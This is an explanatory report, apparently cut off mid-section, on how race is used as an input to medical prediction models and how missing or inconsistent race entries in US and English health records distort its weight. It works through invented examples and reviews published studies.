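# Race as a predictor in medical machine-learning models, and how inconsistent records change its weight

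## What does a medical model do with a patient's race?

Hospitals and clinics use statistical models to estimate how likely a patient is to have or develop a disease, or to return to hospital after going home. Some of these models use the patient's race as an input, along with age, blood pressure and past illnesses. Race is taken from the health record, where it is often missing or wrong, and hospitals do not all use the same categories.

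Researchers and medical societies have argued for years over whether race belongs in such models. A narrower question is how unreliable records of race change its influence on a prediction. Purely random errors usually reduce that influence, because putting people in the wrong groups blurs the differences between groups. But errors and gaps that are correlated with illness, care or place can create or enlarge differences, which could give race more influence than it deserves. Few experiments have tested both whether unreliable records give race extra influence and whether that influence then harms patients.

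In this report, the *race field* is the entry for race, ethnicity or both in a health record. The *weight of race* is how much a model's output depends on that field.

### From a record to a risk

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "clinical prediction model" for a model that estimates the probability that a person has a condition now or will develop it later. Its running example, ADNEX, estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumor is to be malignant. ADNEX's developers built it from the records of 5,909 patients.

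Developers everywhere build medical models in much the same way. They collect data on past patients whose outcomes they know, choose the inputs, and have a computer search for the numbers that bring the calculated risks as close as possible to what actually happened. They then apply those numbers to new patients. Logistic regression, the traditional method, adds up a score and converts it into a probability. Newer machine-learning methods can let the effect of one input depend on the others. With either method, an input can help predict an outcome without causing it, as long as the two are correlated.

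Formulas work on numbers, so developers use one-hot encoding to turn the race field into a set of yes-or-no inputs, one for each possible value. A patient gets a 1 in the column that matches the record and a 0 in the rest. In a regression, developers usually leave one category out as the reference, and the weight for each other category is relative to it. If a patient's race is blank, developers can drop the patient, fill in a guess, or add an "unknown" column, which treats patients with blanks as one more group with its own weight.

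The models in *Validation of 30-Day Pediatric Hospital Readmission Risk Prediction Models* sort children into Hispanic, non-Hispanic Black, non-Hispanic White, and everyone else. The last group combines American Indian, Asian, Pacific Islander and multiracial children with children whose race is unknown or unspecified. An Asian child and a child of unknown race therefore have the same value for race in these models.

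Here is a small logistic model, with invented coefficients, that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. It calculates the risk as 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). The score starts at −3.0 and rises by 0.2 for each decade of age over 50, 0.6 for diabetes, and 0.5 for each hospital stay in the past year. A 70-year-old with diabetes and one stay in the past year scores −3.0 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.5 = −1.5 before adding a term for race.

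| Race entry | Added to the score | Final score | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| White (reference) | 0 | −1.5 | 18.2% |
| Black | +0.4 | −1.1 | 25.0% |
| Asian | −0.2 | −1.7 | 15.4% |
| Unknown | +0.7 | −0.8 | 31.0% |

Suppose the hospital phones every discharged patient whose risk is 20% or more. It calls this patient if the race field is "Black" or blank, but not if it is "White" or "Asian". The patient's age, diabetes and history are the same in all four rows.

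### Coefficient, importance and shift

People who say race has a large or small weight in a model may mean any of three quantities, and one can be large when another is small.

One is the coefficient, such as the 0.4 for "Black" above. It multiplies the odds of readmission by about 1.5 for everyone in that category, but the change in risk depends on the patient's other risk factors. For the 70-year-old, the risk rises by nearly seven percentage points. For a 50-year-old with no diabetes and no earlier stay, it rises only from 4.7% to 6.9%. A coefficient also depends on the reference category. If the developers had made "Black" the reference, the coefficient for "unknown" would have dropped from 0.7 to 0.3 without changing any patient's prediction.

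Many machine-learning models have no single coefficient for race, so researchers often report an importance score instead. One common method is to shuffle the race column among patients and measure how much worse the predictions become. Another is to use SHAP values, which estimate how much one input moved one prediction away from the model's average. An importance score usually summarizes the whole population, so it can hide a large effect on a small group. If one patient in a hundred has an unknown race, and the "unknown" column doubles the odds for each of those patients, the column will still have a low importance score.

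The remaining measure is the average shift in a group's predictions when the model includes race. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) trained one model with race and one without on the same emergency-department data, then compared the predicted chance of admission for each group. The result is easy to interpret because it is in percentage points of risk. But increases and decreases within a group can cancel out, and a model trained without race can recover part of the difference from other inputs that vary with race, such as type of insurance. The comparison therefore measures what race adds to everything else in the record, which may be much less than the change in one patient's prediction if a clerk changed their recorded race.

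### What the entry stands for

*Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025), from the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, defines race as a "sociopolitical construct conceived to describe and categorize people hierarchically". Ethnicity groups people by shared national or regional background and cultural and historical experience. Ancestry is a person's line of descent.

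Racial categories change with politics. In the early twentieth century, many Americans counted Italian, Irish and Jewish people as separate races. From 1997 the federal standard had five race categories and a separate question about Hispanic ethnicity. Since 2024 it has had one combined question with seven categories, including a new one for Middle Eastern or North African people. If a model trained on records from before this change were used on later ones, the new category would be absent from its training data.

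None of these boxes is a genetic measurement, and the National Academies committee called them poor proxies for biology. (A proxy is a variable used in place of one that is unmeasured or badly measured.) *Online database of clinical algorithms with race and ethnicity* (Visweswaran, Sadhu and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of how coarse they are. Prescribing guidelines for the epilepsy drug carbamazepine use race to decide which patients to test for a particular gene variant. The "Asian" box covers people from Indonesia, Hong Kong and Vietnam, more than 10% of whom carry the variant, as well as people from Japan and Korea, fewer than 1.5% of whom do.

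Race predicts health outcomes mostly because it is correlated with things that affect health and that the record measures badly or not at all: income, housing, pollution, discrimination, access to care, and in some cases ancestry. Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues take this position in *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)*, the consensus of a 14-member expert panel. They note that among Americans with prediabetes, Black patients develop diabetes about 35% more often than White patients. A model can use that pattern without containing any explanation of it. The panel warns against reading coefficients as causes, since even in a valid model a coefficient can have the opposite sign from the true causal effect. The 0.4 in the invented model would mean that, in the training records, patients recorded as Black came back to hospital more often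 than the other inputs could account for, not that being Black caused them to return.

### Checking a finished model by race

Race can also serve as an audit variable, even for a model that doesn't take race as an input. Once the model is running, an analyst can sort patients by race and test how well it predicted outcomes in each group. Unlike an input, an audit variable doesn't change a patient's predicted risk and affects only what people conclude about the model. *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models* (Were, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model built for a question unrelated to race, such as one-year mortality for all patients, may still perform differently across racial groups.

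Audits rely on standard measures such as AUROC, calibration and sensitivity. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten of the patients it puts at 10% risk will have the outcome. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, and it depends on the decision threshold, the risk at which doctors act. Doctors using ADNEX often set the threshold at 10%, which means they accept up to nine needlessly extensive operations for each one that removes a cancer.

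A model can do well on one measure and terribly on another. Van Calster and colleagues observe that dividing every probability from the ADNEX model by 100 would not change the model's AUROC, because the ranking of patients would stay the same, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

Comparisons between groups can also mislead. Ladin and colleagues simulated two million patients in two groups, one with a higher rate of the outcome, and then tested the formula that had generated the data, so the model was necessarily correct for both groups.

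| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.683 | 0.684 |
| Calibration: average predicted risk / observed rate | 7.1% / 7.1% | 13.0% / 13.0% |
| Sensitivity at a 10% threshold | 0.42 | 0.78 |

Sensitivity is nearly twice as high in group B simply because more of its members score above 10%. The model also flags 54% of healthy people in group B, compared with 19% in group A. The panel concludes that analysts should compare groups by AUROC and calibration, which seems right for testing whether the model is valid. But the sensitivity gap can still cause harm, because the model fails to flag more than half of the people in group A who have the outcome. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the flag is for.

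One audit of a real model shows why it helps to look at several measures together. *Comparing the performance of screening surveys versus predictive models in identifying patients* tested a model that used health records to predict which emergency patients would need help with social problems. Sensitivity was 0.703 for White patients, 0.591 for Black patients and 0.357 for Hispanic patients. The AUROC was similar for White and Black patients (0.766 and 0.753), so the threshold may account for much of the difference in sensitivity between them. For Hispanic patients the AUROC was only 0.601, which a threshold cannot explain. The model was bad at distinguishing the Hispanic patients who needed help from those who didn't, although the exact figures are imprecise because there were only 203 Hispanic patients.

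Auditing a model requires good race records even if the model doesn't use race as an input. *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED Using eTriggers*, a study at nine hospitals, used race only to describe its patients and to judge whether the findings would apply elsewhere. The race data still came from hospital registration, where one of the categories was "unable to obtain or unknown".

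### How many tools use race

Obra, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development*, reviewed the 690 clinical decision instruments that were on MDCalc, a popular website of medical calculators, in March 2023. They found that 13 of them, or 1.9%, used race or ethnicity as an input. They worked from descriptions of each tool and did not examine the underlying algorithms.

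*What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) gives the other figure, "at least 42" calculators that use race, in the present tense, but the count dates from 2023. That year, Visweswaran and colleagues searched 37 websites and three articles, and they later added three calculators submitted by the public. Their list had 48 entries: 42 risk calculators, five laboratory tests and one treatment recommendation. By the time they published, seven of the 48 had already dropped race, including the standard kidney-function formula and a calculator for vaginal birth after a cesarean, so 42 overstates how many calculators still use race. The figure also has no denominator, so it can't be converted to a percentage and compared with the 1.9%.

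Neither number measures how many patients these tools affect, and one popular formula can affect more people than many rarely used ones combined. More than 65% of American physicians use MDCalc every month.

Both counts also mostly cover published calculators, which anyone can inspect. Visweswaran and colleagues left out the machine-learning software that the US Food and Drug Administration regulates as a medical device, because almost none of its makers disclose enough to show whether race is an input. The nearest thing to a count for machine learning is *Predict, diagnose, and treat chronic kidney disease with machine learning*, a 2023 review of research on that one disease. It found race or ethnicity in the models of 12 out of 68 studies, about 18%. The reviewers assumed that any study that did not list race among its variables had left it out, so the real share may be higher.

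## How reliable are race entries in health records?

A model that uses race learns from entries that registration staff typed, often years before anyone planned to build a model. In several large American datasets, between a tenth and a quarter of those entries are blank. When a patient has both a recorded race and a census answer from their household, the two differ in roughly one case in twelve. The share of entries that match varies widely by group, from nearly all for White patients to almost none for multiracial patients.

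Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen (2025), in *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data*, review about thirty years of research on where errors in these records come from. They identify problems at every step, from defining the categories to asking the question, entering the answer and combining data from different hospitals. Most of the numbers in their review come from other studies, and some appear differently in the originals.

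### At the front desk

A clerk usually records a patient's race, and the entry may date from the patient's first visit. Best practice is to ask the patient, but Tsalidis and colleagues cite research showing that clerks often go by last name or appearance instead, partly because the question makes them uncomfortable. They also cite a study in which 28% of patients were uncomfortable giving the information to a clerk. *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record* (Cowden, Drake and colleagues, 2025) reports that registration staff at a children's hospital system in Kansas City sometimes made assumptions about a family's identity to avoid an awkward conversation.

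English clinics have the same problem. Quayle, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Qualitative interviews to understand methods and systems used to collect ethnicity information*, interviewed 22 people who work with National Health Service (NHS) data. The NHS has one code, "not stated", for patients who refuse to answer and another, "not known", for patients who weren't asked or couldn't reply. Interviewees said that staff sometimes enter "not stated" instead of asking, so a recorded refusal may mean that staff were too embarrassed to ask. If the patient's answer is unclear, staff may go by country of birth. One interviewee suspected that staff are less likely to ask people who look White British. These accounts are second-hand, because the study didn't include the staff who routinely ask the question, but they fit the American accounts.

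### What the menu allows

Even when clerks ask patients their race, they can only enter what the software accepts. *Discrepancies in Race and Ethnicity Documentation* reports that clerks at the US National Institutes of Health hospital first asked whether the patient was Hispanic or Latino, then offered six options: White, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, Native American, multiple races, or unknown. The exported data also contained "Don't Know", which was not one of the six options.

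Freed, Bogan and colleagues studied three Michigan health systems that offered 6, 17 and 49 options for race (*Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems*, 2024). The longest list had separate entries for "Black", "African American" and "Black or African American", so two clerks could hear the same answer and choose different codes.

Software menus can also cause errors. In a children's emergency department, *Gaps in the Identification of Child Race and Ethnicity* traced many misidentifications to software that required both a race and an ethnicity, which doesn't suit families who consider "Hispanic" a complete answer. The software also let staff select several races, but they did not use this feature.

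The best evidence on how the menus in record systems affect race entries comes from Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026). *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information* linked the primary-care records of 5.86 million Americans to their census and census-survey answers. About 125,000 patients had a single race in the medical record but several in the census data. Of these, 86% came from practices that had over 1,000 patients but no multiracial patients on file. A practice that size very likely has some multiracial patients, so its system probably accepted only one race. Similarly, ten of the 1,290 practices accounted for 28% of the patients who were listed as Hispanic in the census data but not in the medical record.

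### Merging the codes

Developers who use data from more than one hospital have to translate each hospital's codes into a shared list. Tsalidis and colleagues had to do this for CHoRUS, a federally funded project assembling the records of more than 100,000 critically ill patients for AI research. All its hospitals used the two standard ethnicity options, but some supplied over 100 subcategories. Some had a single "multiracial" option, while others had patients check every race that applied.

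Cook, Espinoza and colleagues (2022), in *Issues With Variability in Electronic Health Record Data About Race and Ethnicity*, examined a national COVID-19 database that merged the records of 6.5 million patients from 56 institutions. The institutions had used 21 different codes for "White", 24 for "Black or African American" and 29 for missing data, most often a zero. After the merger, 79.3% of patients had one of the five standard race categories. Outright mistakes in translating the codes affected only 0.6% of the data, but Black and Hispanic patients were overrepresented among the affected records.

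The database managers categorized some patients differently despite identical original entries. They put 388 patients recorded as Asian Indian under "Asian" but left another 1,534 in a separate category. At the request of the National Institutes of Health, they also hid American Indian and Alaska Native patients within "Other", where most of the remaining patients were Hispanic. A model trained on this database would learn one weight for "Other" from two groups with little in common.

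Merging race categories loses detail even when everyone follows the rules. In *Information Loss in Harmonizing Granular Race and Ethnicity Data*, Wang, Grossetta Nardini and colleagues (2020) let 1,211 adults in the eastern Caribbean choose any number of labels from a list that included "Caribbean" and "East Indian". Translating their answers into US federal categories put 27.9% of participants into "more than one race", which does not distinguish someone who chose Black and Asian from someone who chose White and Hispanic.

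A non-Hispanic child with one Black and one White parent could be recorded differently depending on the source. Ouyang and colleagues would classify the child as multiracial. Freed and colleagues would have counted the child as Black when they merged categories. A practice that accepts only one race would record whichever one the clerk or parent picked, and the pediatric readmission models described earlier would put the child in their leftover group.

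Analysts of English data also have to choose between conflicting entries, because each visit may add a new one to a patient's record. *Understanding the quality of ethnicity data recorded in health-related administrative data sources* (Razieh, Powell and colleagues, 2025) compared using the most recent entry with using the most common one. The most common entry agreed slightly better with the census, but using it left 5.6% of people in the general-practice data with an unresolved tie, compared with 0.3% when using the most recent. NHS England uses the most recent entry and another national health body uses the most common, so they can count the same person in different ethnic groups.

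### How many entries are blank

Tsalidis and colleagues report in their review that 57.9% of the 2.5 million patients in one New York City healthcare system had no race or ethnicity identified, and that 66.5% of patients who recorded these details themselves chose different categories from those on file. Both figures come from *Challenges with quality of race and ethnicity data in observational databases* (Polubriaginof, Ryan and colleagues, 2019), whose abstract gives them as 57% of 2.4 million and 66%.

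The 57% is the share of entries that were unknown. It would be a mistake to quote the 66% as the share of entries that are wrong, because a patient who fills in a blank also ends up with an answer that differs from the record. Of the patients who recorded their own race and ethnicity, 86% gave a usable answer. If 57% of them had started with blanks, filling those in could account for about 49 of the 66 percentage points.

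New York is also an extreme case among the large datasets.

| Records | Patients | No usable entry |
|---|---|---|
| New York City system (Polubriaginof and colleagues) | 2.4 million | 57% |
| Two large US databases (Polubriaginof and colleagues) | 160 million | 25% |
| US primary care (Ouyang and colleagues) | 5.86 million | 19.3% |
| US COVID-19 database, race only (Cook and colleagues) | 6.5 million | 11.3% |
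| Three Michigan children's systems, race only (Freed and colleagues) | 4,333 | 2–10% |
| English hospitals, "not stated" or "not known" (Razieh and colleagues) | 47.8 million | 19–22% |
| English general practice, "not stated" or "not known" (Razieh and colleagues) | 43.5 million | 2–3% |

These rates are not strictly comparable because researchers define missing entries differently. The 11.3% for the COVID-19 database excludes patients who refused to answer or were listed as "Other". *Recording of wider determinants of health in UK primary care* counts "unknown" as a completed entry. Some health systems barely collect race. A review by Chow, Senthinathan and colleagues (2025), *Recommendations to improve race identification in health records*, includes a study of family practices in a University of Toronto network, where only 1.4% of records included race.

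Race entries are missing more often for some groups than for others. Ouyang and colleagues linked medical records to the census to identify the race of patients whose entries were blank. The entry was missing for 17.7% of White patients, 35.2% of Asian patients and 39.1% of Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients. A developer with only the medical records could not discover this difference. If blanks are also related to illness or care, a model can use the blank itself as a predictor, which is the subject of the next section.

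### How many entries are wrong

Researchers measure errors by comparing the race in the record with the race that patients or their parents report. In the study by Ouyang and colleagues, 4.7 million people had an entry in both the record and the census, and the two entries differed for 8.0% of them. The figure falls to 5.4% if a single race in the record counts as a match when it is one of several that the person reported to the census.

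The study's counts imply that agreement between the medical record and the census varies widely by group. Among people with an entry in both sources, the two disagreed for under 2% of those the census listed as White, 14% of those it listed as Asian, 43% of Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, and more than 99% of multiracial people. About four in five patients whose medical record listed them as Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, the smallest group, had a different census answer. That group has only a few thousand real members, so a low error rate among millions of White patients is enough to make most of its entries wrong.

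Wrong entries also tend to list patients as White. Two-thirds of the people with conflicting entries were White according to the medical record, but only 15% were according to the census. These people were also younger than those whose entries matched, and more of them lived in the most socially vulnerable neighborhoods (23.5% against 14.8%). The errors can't be treated as purely random noise because they are related to age and place, which both affect health. A later section explains how this changes the weight of race in a model.

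Freed and colleagues found a similar pattern in children. They asked 4,333 parents to fill in a form with the same options as their own hospital's software, then compared the answers with the child's record. The two matched on every race for only 41% to 78% of children, depending on the health system. After the researchers merged the options into five or six broad groups, agreement rose to between 79% and 88%.

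That comparison counts most blanks as mismatches. Without the children who had no race on file, agreement is 87% to 89% in all three systems. Much of the remaining gap between hospitals therefore came from missing entries rather than wrong ones. An error rate of 11% to 13% is still high for such broad groups.

An entry of "Black" was very reliable in these hospitals, where at least 97% of the parents agreed with it. But only 71% to 91% of the children whose parents called them Black had that entry, and the entries for the rest were mostly blank, "other" or "White". The records identified 33% to 81% of Hispanic children. Staff also did not always use an available category. One system had a "Middle Eastern or North African" category, but its records placed only 8 of 51 such children there and listed 33 as White.

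Adult records can have the same weakness. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites a comparison with self-report in which the records identified 70.9% of Black patients and 83.8% of Hispanic patients, and almost never gave either label to anyone else. Error rates can be substantial even in a mostly White population. *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data* reports a survey of 117 patients at one medical center, 79% of them White, in which patients' answers differed from their records on race for 13% and on ethnicity for 6%.

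Race entries are least reliable almost everywhere for patients with more than one identity. Cowden and colleagues surveyed the caregivers of 561 children and found that the health record did not match the caregiver's answer for about a quarter of them. Caregivers reported more than one race or ethnicity for 26.8% of the children, but the records listed more than one for only 11.6%, and correctly did so for just 35% of the children with several identities. Caregivers reported that 42 children were part American Indian or Alaska Native, but the records showed any such identity for only six.

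English records are more accurate overall, but the differences between groups are just as striking. Razieh and colleagues linked four NHS sources, each covering up to 47.8 million people, to the 2021 census. For each ethnic category in the NHS records, they calculated the share of people who had chosen the same category in the census, excluding those with no stated ethnicity.

| Entry in the health record | Same category in the census |
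|---|---|
| White British | at least 96% |
| Bangladeshi | at least 93% |
| Pakistani | at least 87% |
| Indian | at least 83% |
| Chinese | at least 80% |
| Black African, Black Caribbean | 70–86% |
| Mixed categories | at most 75% |
| Any other ethnic group | at most 25% |
| Other Black | at most 19% |
| Gypsy or Irish Traveller | at most 6% |

The high figure for Bangladeshi patients shows that entries for minority patients can be reliable. Specific, familiar labels are more reliable than catch-all ones. Merging the 18 categories into five raises overall agreement from 86–92% to 93–96%, because many conflicts are between similar categories such as "Black African" and "Other Black". Some of the unreliability arises because the hospital data still use the 2001 list of categories, which has no option for Arab people or for Gypsies and Irish Travellers.

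### Entries that change between visits

Researchers can also test reliability without an outside standard by checking whether a patient's entry stays the same across visits. Salhi, Macy and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency of Discordant Documentation of Patient Race and Ethnicity*, followed patients who made at least two emergency visits to the same hospital or health system in Michigan between late 2018 and late 2021. The recorded race or ethnicity changed for 6,913 of 403,587 adults (1.7%) and 8,523 of 121,839 children (7.0%).

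This study's figures imply that the race entry changed for no more than about 1.4% of Black adults. A University of Michigan press release, *Same ER. Same patient. Different visit. Different race and ethnicity?*, put the share at nearly 26%, which is impossible. The study had 89,212 adults whose first entry was Black, and 26% of them would be about 23,000 people, more than three times the number of adults of all races whose entries changed. In the paper, 25.8% is the share of *children with changed entries* who were first listed as Black. Those children were about 5% of the Black children in the study.

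Entries were unstable mainly for multiracial adults, about 38% of whom had a different entry at a later visit, compared with 0.8% of White adults. A larger set of general-practice records in England shows a similar pattern. Of the 19.6 million patients with a recorded ethnicity in *Consistency, completeness and external validity of ethnicity recording*, 3.1% had at least one earlier entry that conflicted with the latest. The rate was 1.1% for White patients, 6.4% for Asian patients, 14.6% for Black patients and 32.2% for patients of mixed ethnicity.

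Low rates of change are only weak evidence of accuracy. If a clerk guesses wrong and later staff copy the guess, the entry is consistent but wrong. The Michigan registry also couldn't track patients between health systems, where a new clerk would record race again. Tsalidis and colleagues cite an older study of patients admitted to two different hospitals. White and Black patients usually had the same race recorded at both, but agreement was very low for everyone else.

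### Is self-report the right answer?

Nearly all these error rates are measured against self-reported race, which is assumed to be correct. Race is a social category, so no laboratory test can settle a disagreement between a patient and a clerk, and the patient knows more about their own background than the clerk does. Partly for this reason, self-identification is the preferred method in US federal standards, and *Statistical Accuracy of Administratively Recorded Race/Ethnicity in the Military Health System* describes it as the gold standard.

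But people's own answers about race also vary. Ouyang and colleagues compared the answers of 270,230 people who appeared in both the 2020 census and a census survey conducted within a year or two of it, and 5.1% did not match. Among 4.84 million people in more than one census between 2000 and 2020, 7.2% had answers that did not match. Some mismatches reflect changes in how people see themselves, and some come from changes in the questions. Others occur because one member of a household fills in the form for everyone, so a "self-reported" race can be a spouse's or parent's opinion.

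The race entry in a child's record almost always depends on someone else's report. Cowden and colleagues also asked the teenagers in their study how they identified. Of the 96 who named at least one identity, 18 had a caregiver who answered differently, often only in how specific the answer was, as when a teenager said "Mexican" and the caregiver added "Hispanic". Another ten teenagers weren't sure how they identified. The wording of the question also matters. This survey invited families to add any other words for the child's heritage, but the hospital's registration form did not, so the record may have missed some multiracial children because of the form's wording rather than a clerk's error.

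Race entries in medical records are less reliable than those in the census. They differ from the census in 8.0% of comparisons, while the census differs from its own survey in 5.1%. Both figures count a partial match for a multiracial person as a mismatch. If partial matches count as agreement, the figure for medical records falls to 5.4%, but it is then not comparable with the census's 5.1%. A fifth of the patients have no entry to compare.

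Razieh and colleagues point out that health records do not show whether a race entry came from the patient or a member of staff. An entry of "Black" may reflect either how a patient describes themselves or how a receptionist saw them. The two can have different connections to health, but the training data codes them identically.

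## How can a missing race entry predict illness or death?

A blank race entry can predict death if the reason it was left blank also affected the patient's chance of survival. Suppose an ambulance brings in an unconscious man with no papers and no relatives, and he dies before anyone can ask about his race. If enough blanks arise this way, patients in a model's "unknown" column will die more often than others, and the model will give that column a positive weight. When missing data helps predict an outcome, statisticians call it *informative missingness*.

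The weight on a missing race entry can also be negative. People with minor complaints often leave before anyone asks their race, and a blank is then associated with good health. An "unknown" column can therefore raise predicted risk in one dataset and lower it in another.

### Three kinds of missing data

Statisticians sort missing data into three kinds, following a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. Race is *missing completely at random* if every patient has the same chance of a blank entry, as when a software fault randomly deletes one entry in fifty. It is *missing at random* if that chance depends only on information in the dataset. For example, a walk-in clinic might ask fewer patients about race than the main hospital. If each record names the site, and the blanks follow no pattern among patients at the same site, the data are missing at random.

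Race is *missing not at random* if the chance of a blank depends on the patient's race or on something nobody recorded, even after an analyst accounts for everything in the dataset. For example, members of one group might refuse to answer more often, or clerks might leave race blank for unconscious patients in a dataset with no measure of consciousness.

The second kind's name, "missing at random", is misleading because the gaps can follow strong patterns. El Mir, de Sousa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Moving beyond the empty cell* that health data are "essentially never" missing at random, because social barriers and staff decisions shape what gets recorded. That is plausible in the everyday sense of the phrase, but in the technical sense it depends on what else is in the dataset. Adding one column, such as the site, can move data from the third kind to the second. Analysts usually can't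 tell which kind they have, because the available data cannot confirm why values are missing (Lee 2019, *A New Insight Into Missing Data in Intensive Care Unit Patient Profiles*).

Blanks can predict the outcome under the second or third kind of missingness. If the walk-in clinic's patients are healthier than the hospital's, "unknown" race will predict good health unless the model includes the site.

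### Blanks and severe illness

Researchers first studied informative missingness mainly in laboratory tests. Lee trained models on intensive-care records using only whether each of 36 common tests had a result. A logistic regression predicted death within 30 days of leaving intensive care with an AUROC of 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. Doctors order tests for patients they are worried about, so the presence of a result reflects a medical judgment. Doctors don't decide whether to record a patient's race, so any link between a blank race entry and death must arise another way, such as through registration.

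The link can still be strong. Mundkur, Callaghan and colleagues (2017), in *Use of Electronic Health Record Data to Evaluate the Impact of Race*, studied 14,684 adults in intensive care at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2008. Of the 1,580 patients without a known race, 27.4% died within 30 days, the highest rate of any group. After adjustment for other factors, their odds of death were twice those of White patients. Doubled odds correspond to a coefficient of about 0.7, the same as for "unknown" in the earlier invented readmission model.

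The most likely explanation is that the sickest patients could not answer questions and some died before their families arrived, but the death rates alone can't establish this. Whatever the reason, the missing entries also cast doubt on the study's other comparisons. Black and Asian patients had lower adjusted odds of death than White patients (odds ratios of 0.62 and 0.64). But there were more patients of unknown race than Black patients (1,311), and about 430 of those with unknown race died. If a large share of those 430 were Black, the true gap between Black and White patients would be smaller.

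Edhi, Haddad and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Unknown Race/Ethnicity on Mortality and Use of Machine Learning*, found a similar pattern among 38,578 intensive-care patients, 12.56% of whom had no known race or ethnicity. Over 90 days, these patients died at 1.20 times the rate of the others. After adjustment for other differences between the patients, the figure rose to 1.38, so those differences don't explain the gap. A machine-learning model also raised more false alarms for the unknown group, although its AUROC was above 0.8 in both groups. The model isn't necessarily faulty, because a higher death rate can by itself produce more false alarms, as it did in the simulation by Ladin and colleagues.

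Mundkur and colleagues, Edhi and colleagues, and Lee all used versions of one database from the same Boston hospital, covering overlapping years, so their findings do not independently confirm one another. It remains unclear how common the pattern is in other intensive-care units.

### How gaps can create a racial difference

Blanks can also distort the weights of the recorded races. In this invented example, a hospital treats 8,000 patients from group A and 2,000 from group B. In each group, 10% are severely ill. Regardless of race, 40% of severely ill patients and 8% of other patients die, so the death rate in both groups is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 8% = 11.2%.

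Clerks record the race of every patient in group A. In group B they record it for 90% of ordinary cases but only 50% of severe ones, perhaps because more patients in group B need an interpreter and nobody calls one in an emergency. As a result, 1,720 patients are recorded as B and 280 have a blank entry, with 100 severely ill patients in each set.

| Race entry | Patients | Deaths | Death rate | Odds ratio against A |
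|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 896 | 11.2% | 1 |
| B | 1,720 | 170 | 9.9% | 0.87 |
| Unknown | 280 | 54 | 19.4% | 1.91 |

A model with no measure of severity would give "B" a coefficient of −0.14 and "unknown" a coefficient of +0.65. The coefficient for "B" would be negative because the clerks did not record the race of half of B's sickest patients, but an analyst might conclude that members of group B are hardier than members of group A. If the model included an accurate measure of severity, both coefficients would be zero. Real models have partial measures, such as blood pressure and lab results, which would remove only part of the effect.

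The two false weights have different causes. "Unknown" gets its weight because race is more often left blank for severe cases. The difference between groups A and B appears because this happens in only one of them. If clerks missed the same shares of severe and ordinary cases in group A as in group B, the recorded death rate would be 9.9% in both groups, but "unknown" would still have more than twice the odds of death of either.

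Gaps like these might explain part of the low odds of death among Black and Asian patients in Boston, but probably not all of it. Even if the clerks in the example recorded none of B's severe cases, the odds ratio for B would fall only to 0.69.

### Blanks and mild illness

In English emergency departments, ethnicity is more often missing from the records of patients who need less care. Dean and Ruddle (2026), in *Using classification and regression trees (CART) to investigate unknown ethnicity records*, analyzed 24.2 million visits from the 2023–24 financial year, 14.9% of which had no known ethnicity.

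| Lower contact with care | Unknown | Higher contact with care | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor condition | 19.1% | Very urgent condition | 10.8% |
| Under 1 hour in the department | 18.1% | 24–48 hours in the department | 8.8% |
| One visit in the year | 17.2% | More than ten visits | 9.4% |
| Minor injury unit or walk-in center | 38.0% | Accident and emergency department | 11.4% |

Staff have another chance to ask about ethnicity when a patient has a long stay or comes back. In records without an ethnicity, entries about tests and treatments were also missing about 15 percentage points more often, probably in part because patients with minor complaints had fewer tests and treatments. According to a University of Oxford infographic, ethnicity is also missing more often from UK general-practice records for people who are younger, male or healthy.

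These figures are compatible with the ones from Boston. Nearly everyone in intensive care is seriously ill and stays long enough to be asked their race, so the patients whose race is still missing may be unusually sick. Dean and Ruddle also left out patients who were dead on arrival and visits with no patient identifier, which would exclude some of the patients most likely to show the opposite pattern.

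English data on prostate cancer show how strongly a missing ethnicity entry can be associated with survival. *Lifetime risk of being diagnosed with, or dying from, prostate cancer* (Lloyd, Hounsome et al., 2015) examined new cases and deaths from 2008 to 2010. Ethnicity was unknown for 25.8% of the 102,252 new cases but only 4.6% of the 24,363 deaths. Death certificates in England do not include ethnicity, so the study took it mainly from hospital records. Many men with prostate cancer never need a hospital stay, and outpatient clinics and family doctors seldom recorded ethnicity. By the time a man died of the disease, he had probably been in hospital and had his ethnicity recorded there.

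These counts give 31 deaths per 100 new cases among men with a known ethnicity and four per 100 among the rest. These are not survival rates, because many of the men who died were diagnosed before 2008. But a model trained on such data could easily learn to associate unknown ethnicity with a lower risk of death. It would in effect be using information recorded after diagnosis. At the time of diagnosis, a blank may mean only that a man has not yet been in hospital, and the model would then give him a falsely low risk.

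### Two blanks with opposite weights

A blank can mean different things even in two fields on the same form. *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (Bosschieter, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used data on births at 20 hospitals in the northwestern United States. Its models calculate a separate contribution to risk for each input and add most of them up, so a reader can see the weight of each race category after adjustment for the other inputs. The models treat missing race and missing Hispanic ethnicity as separate categories.

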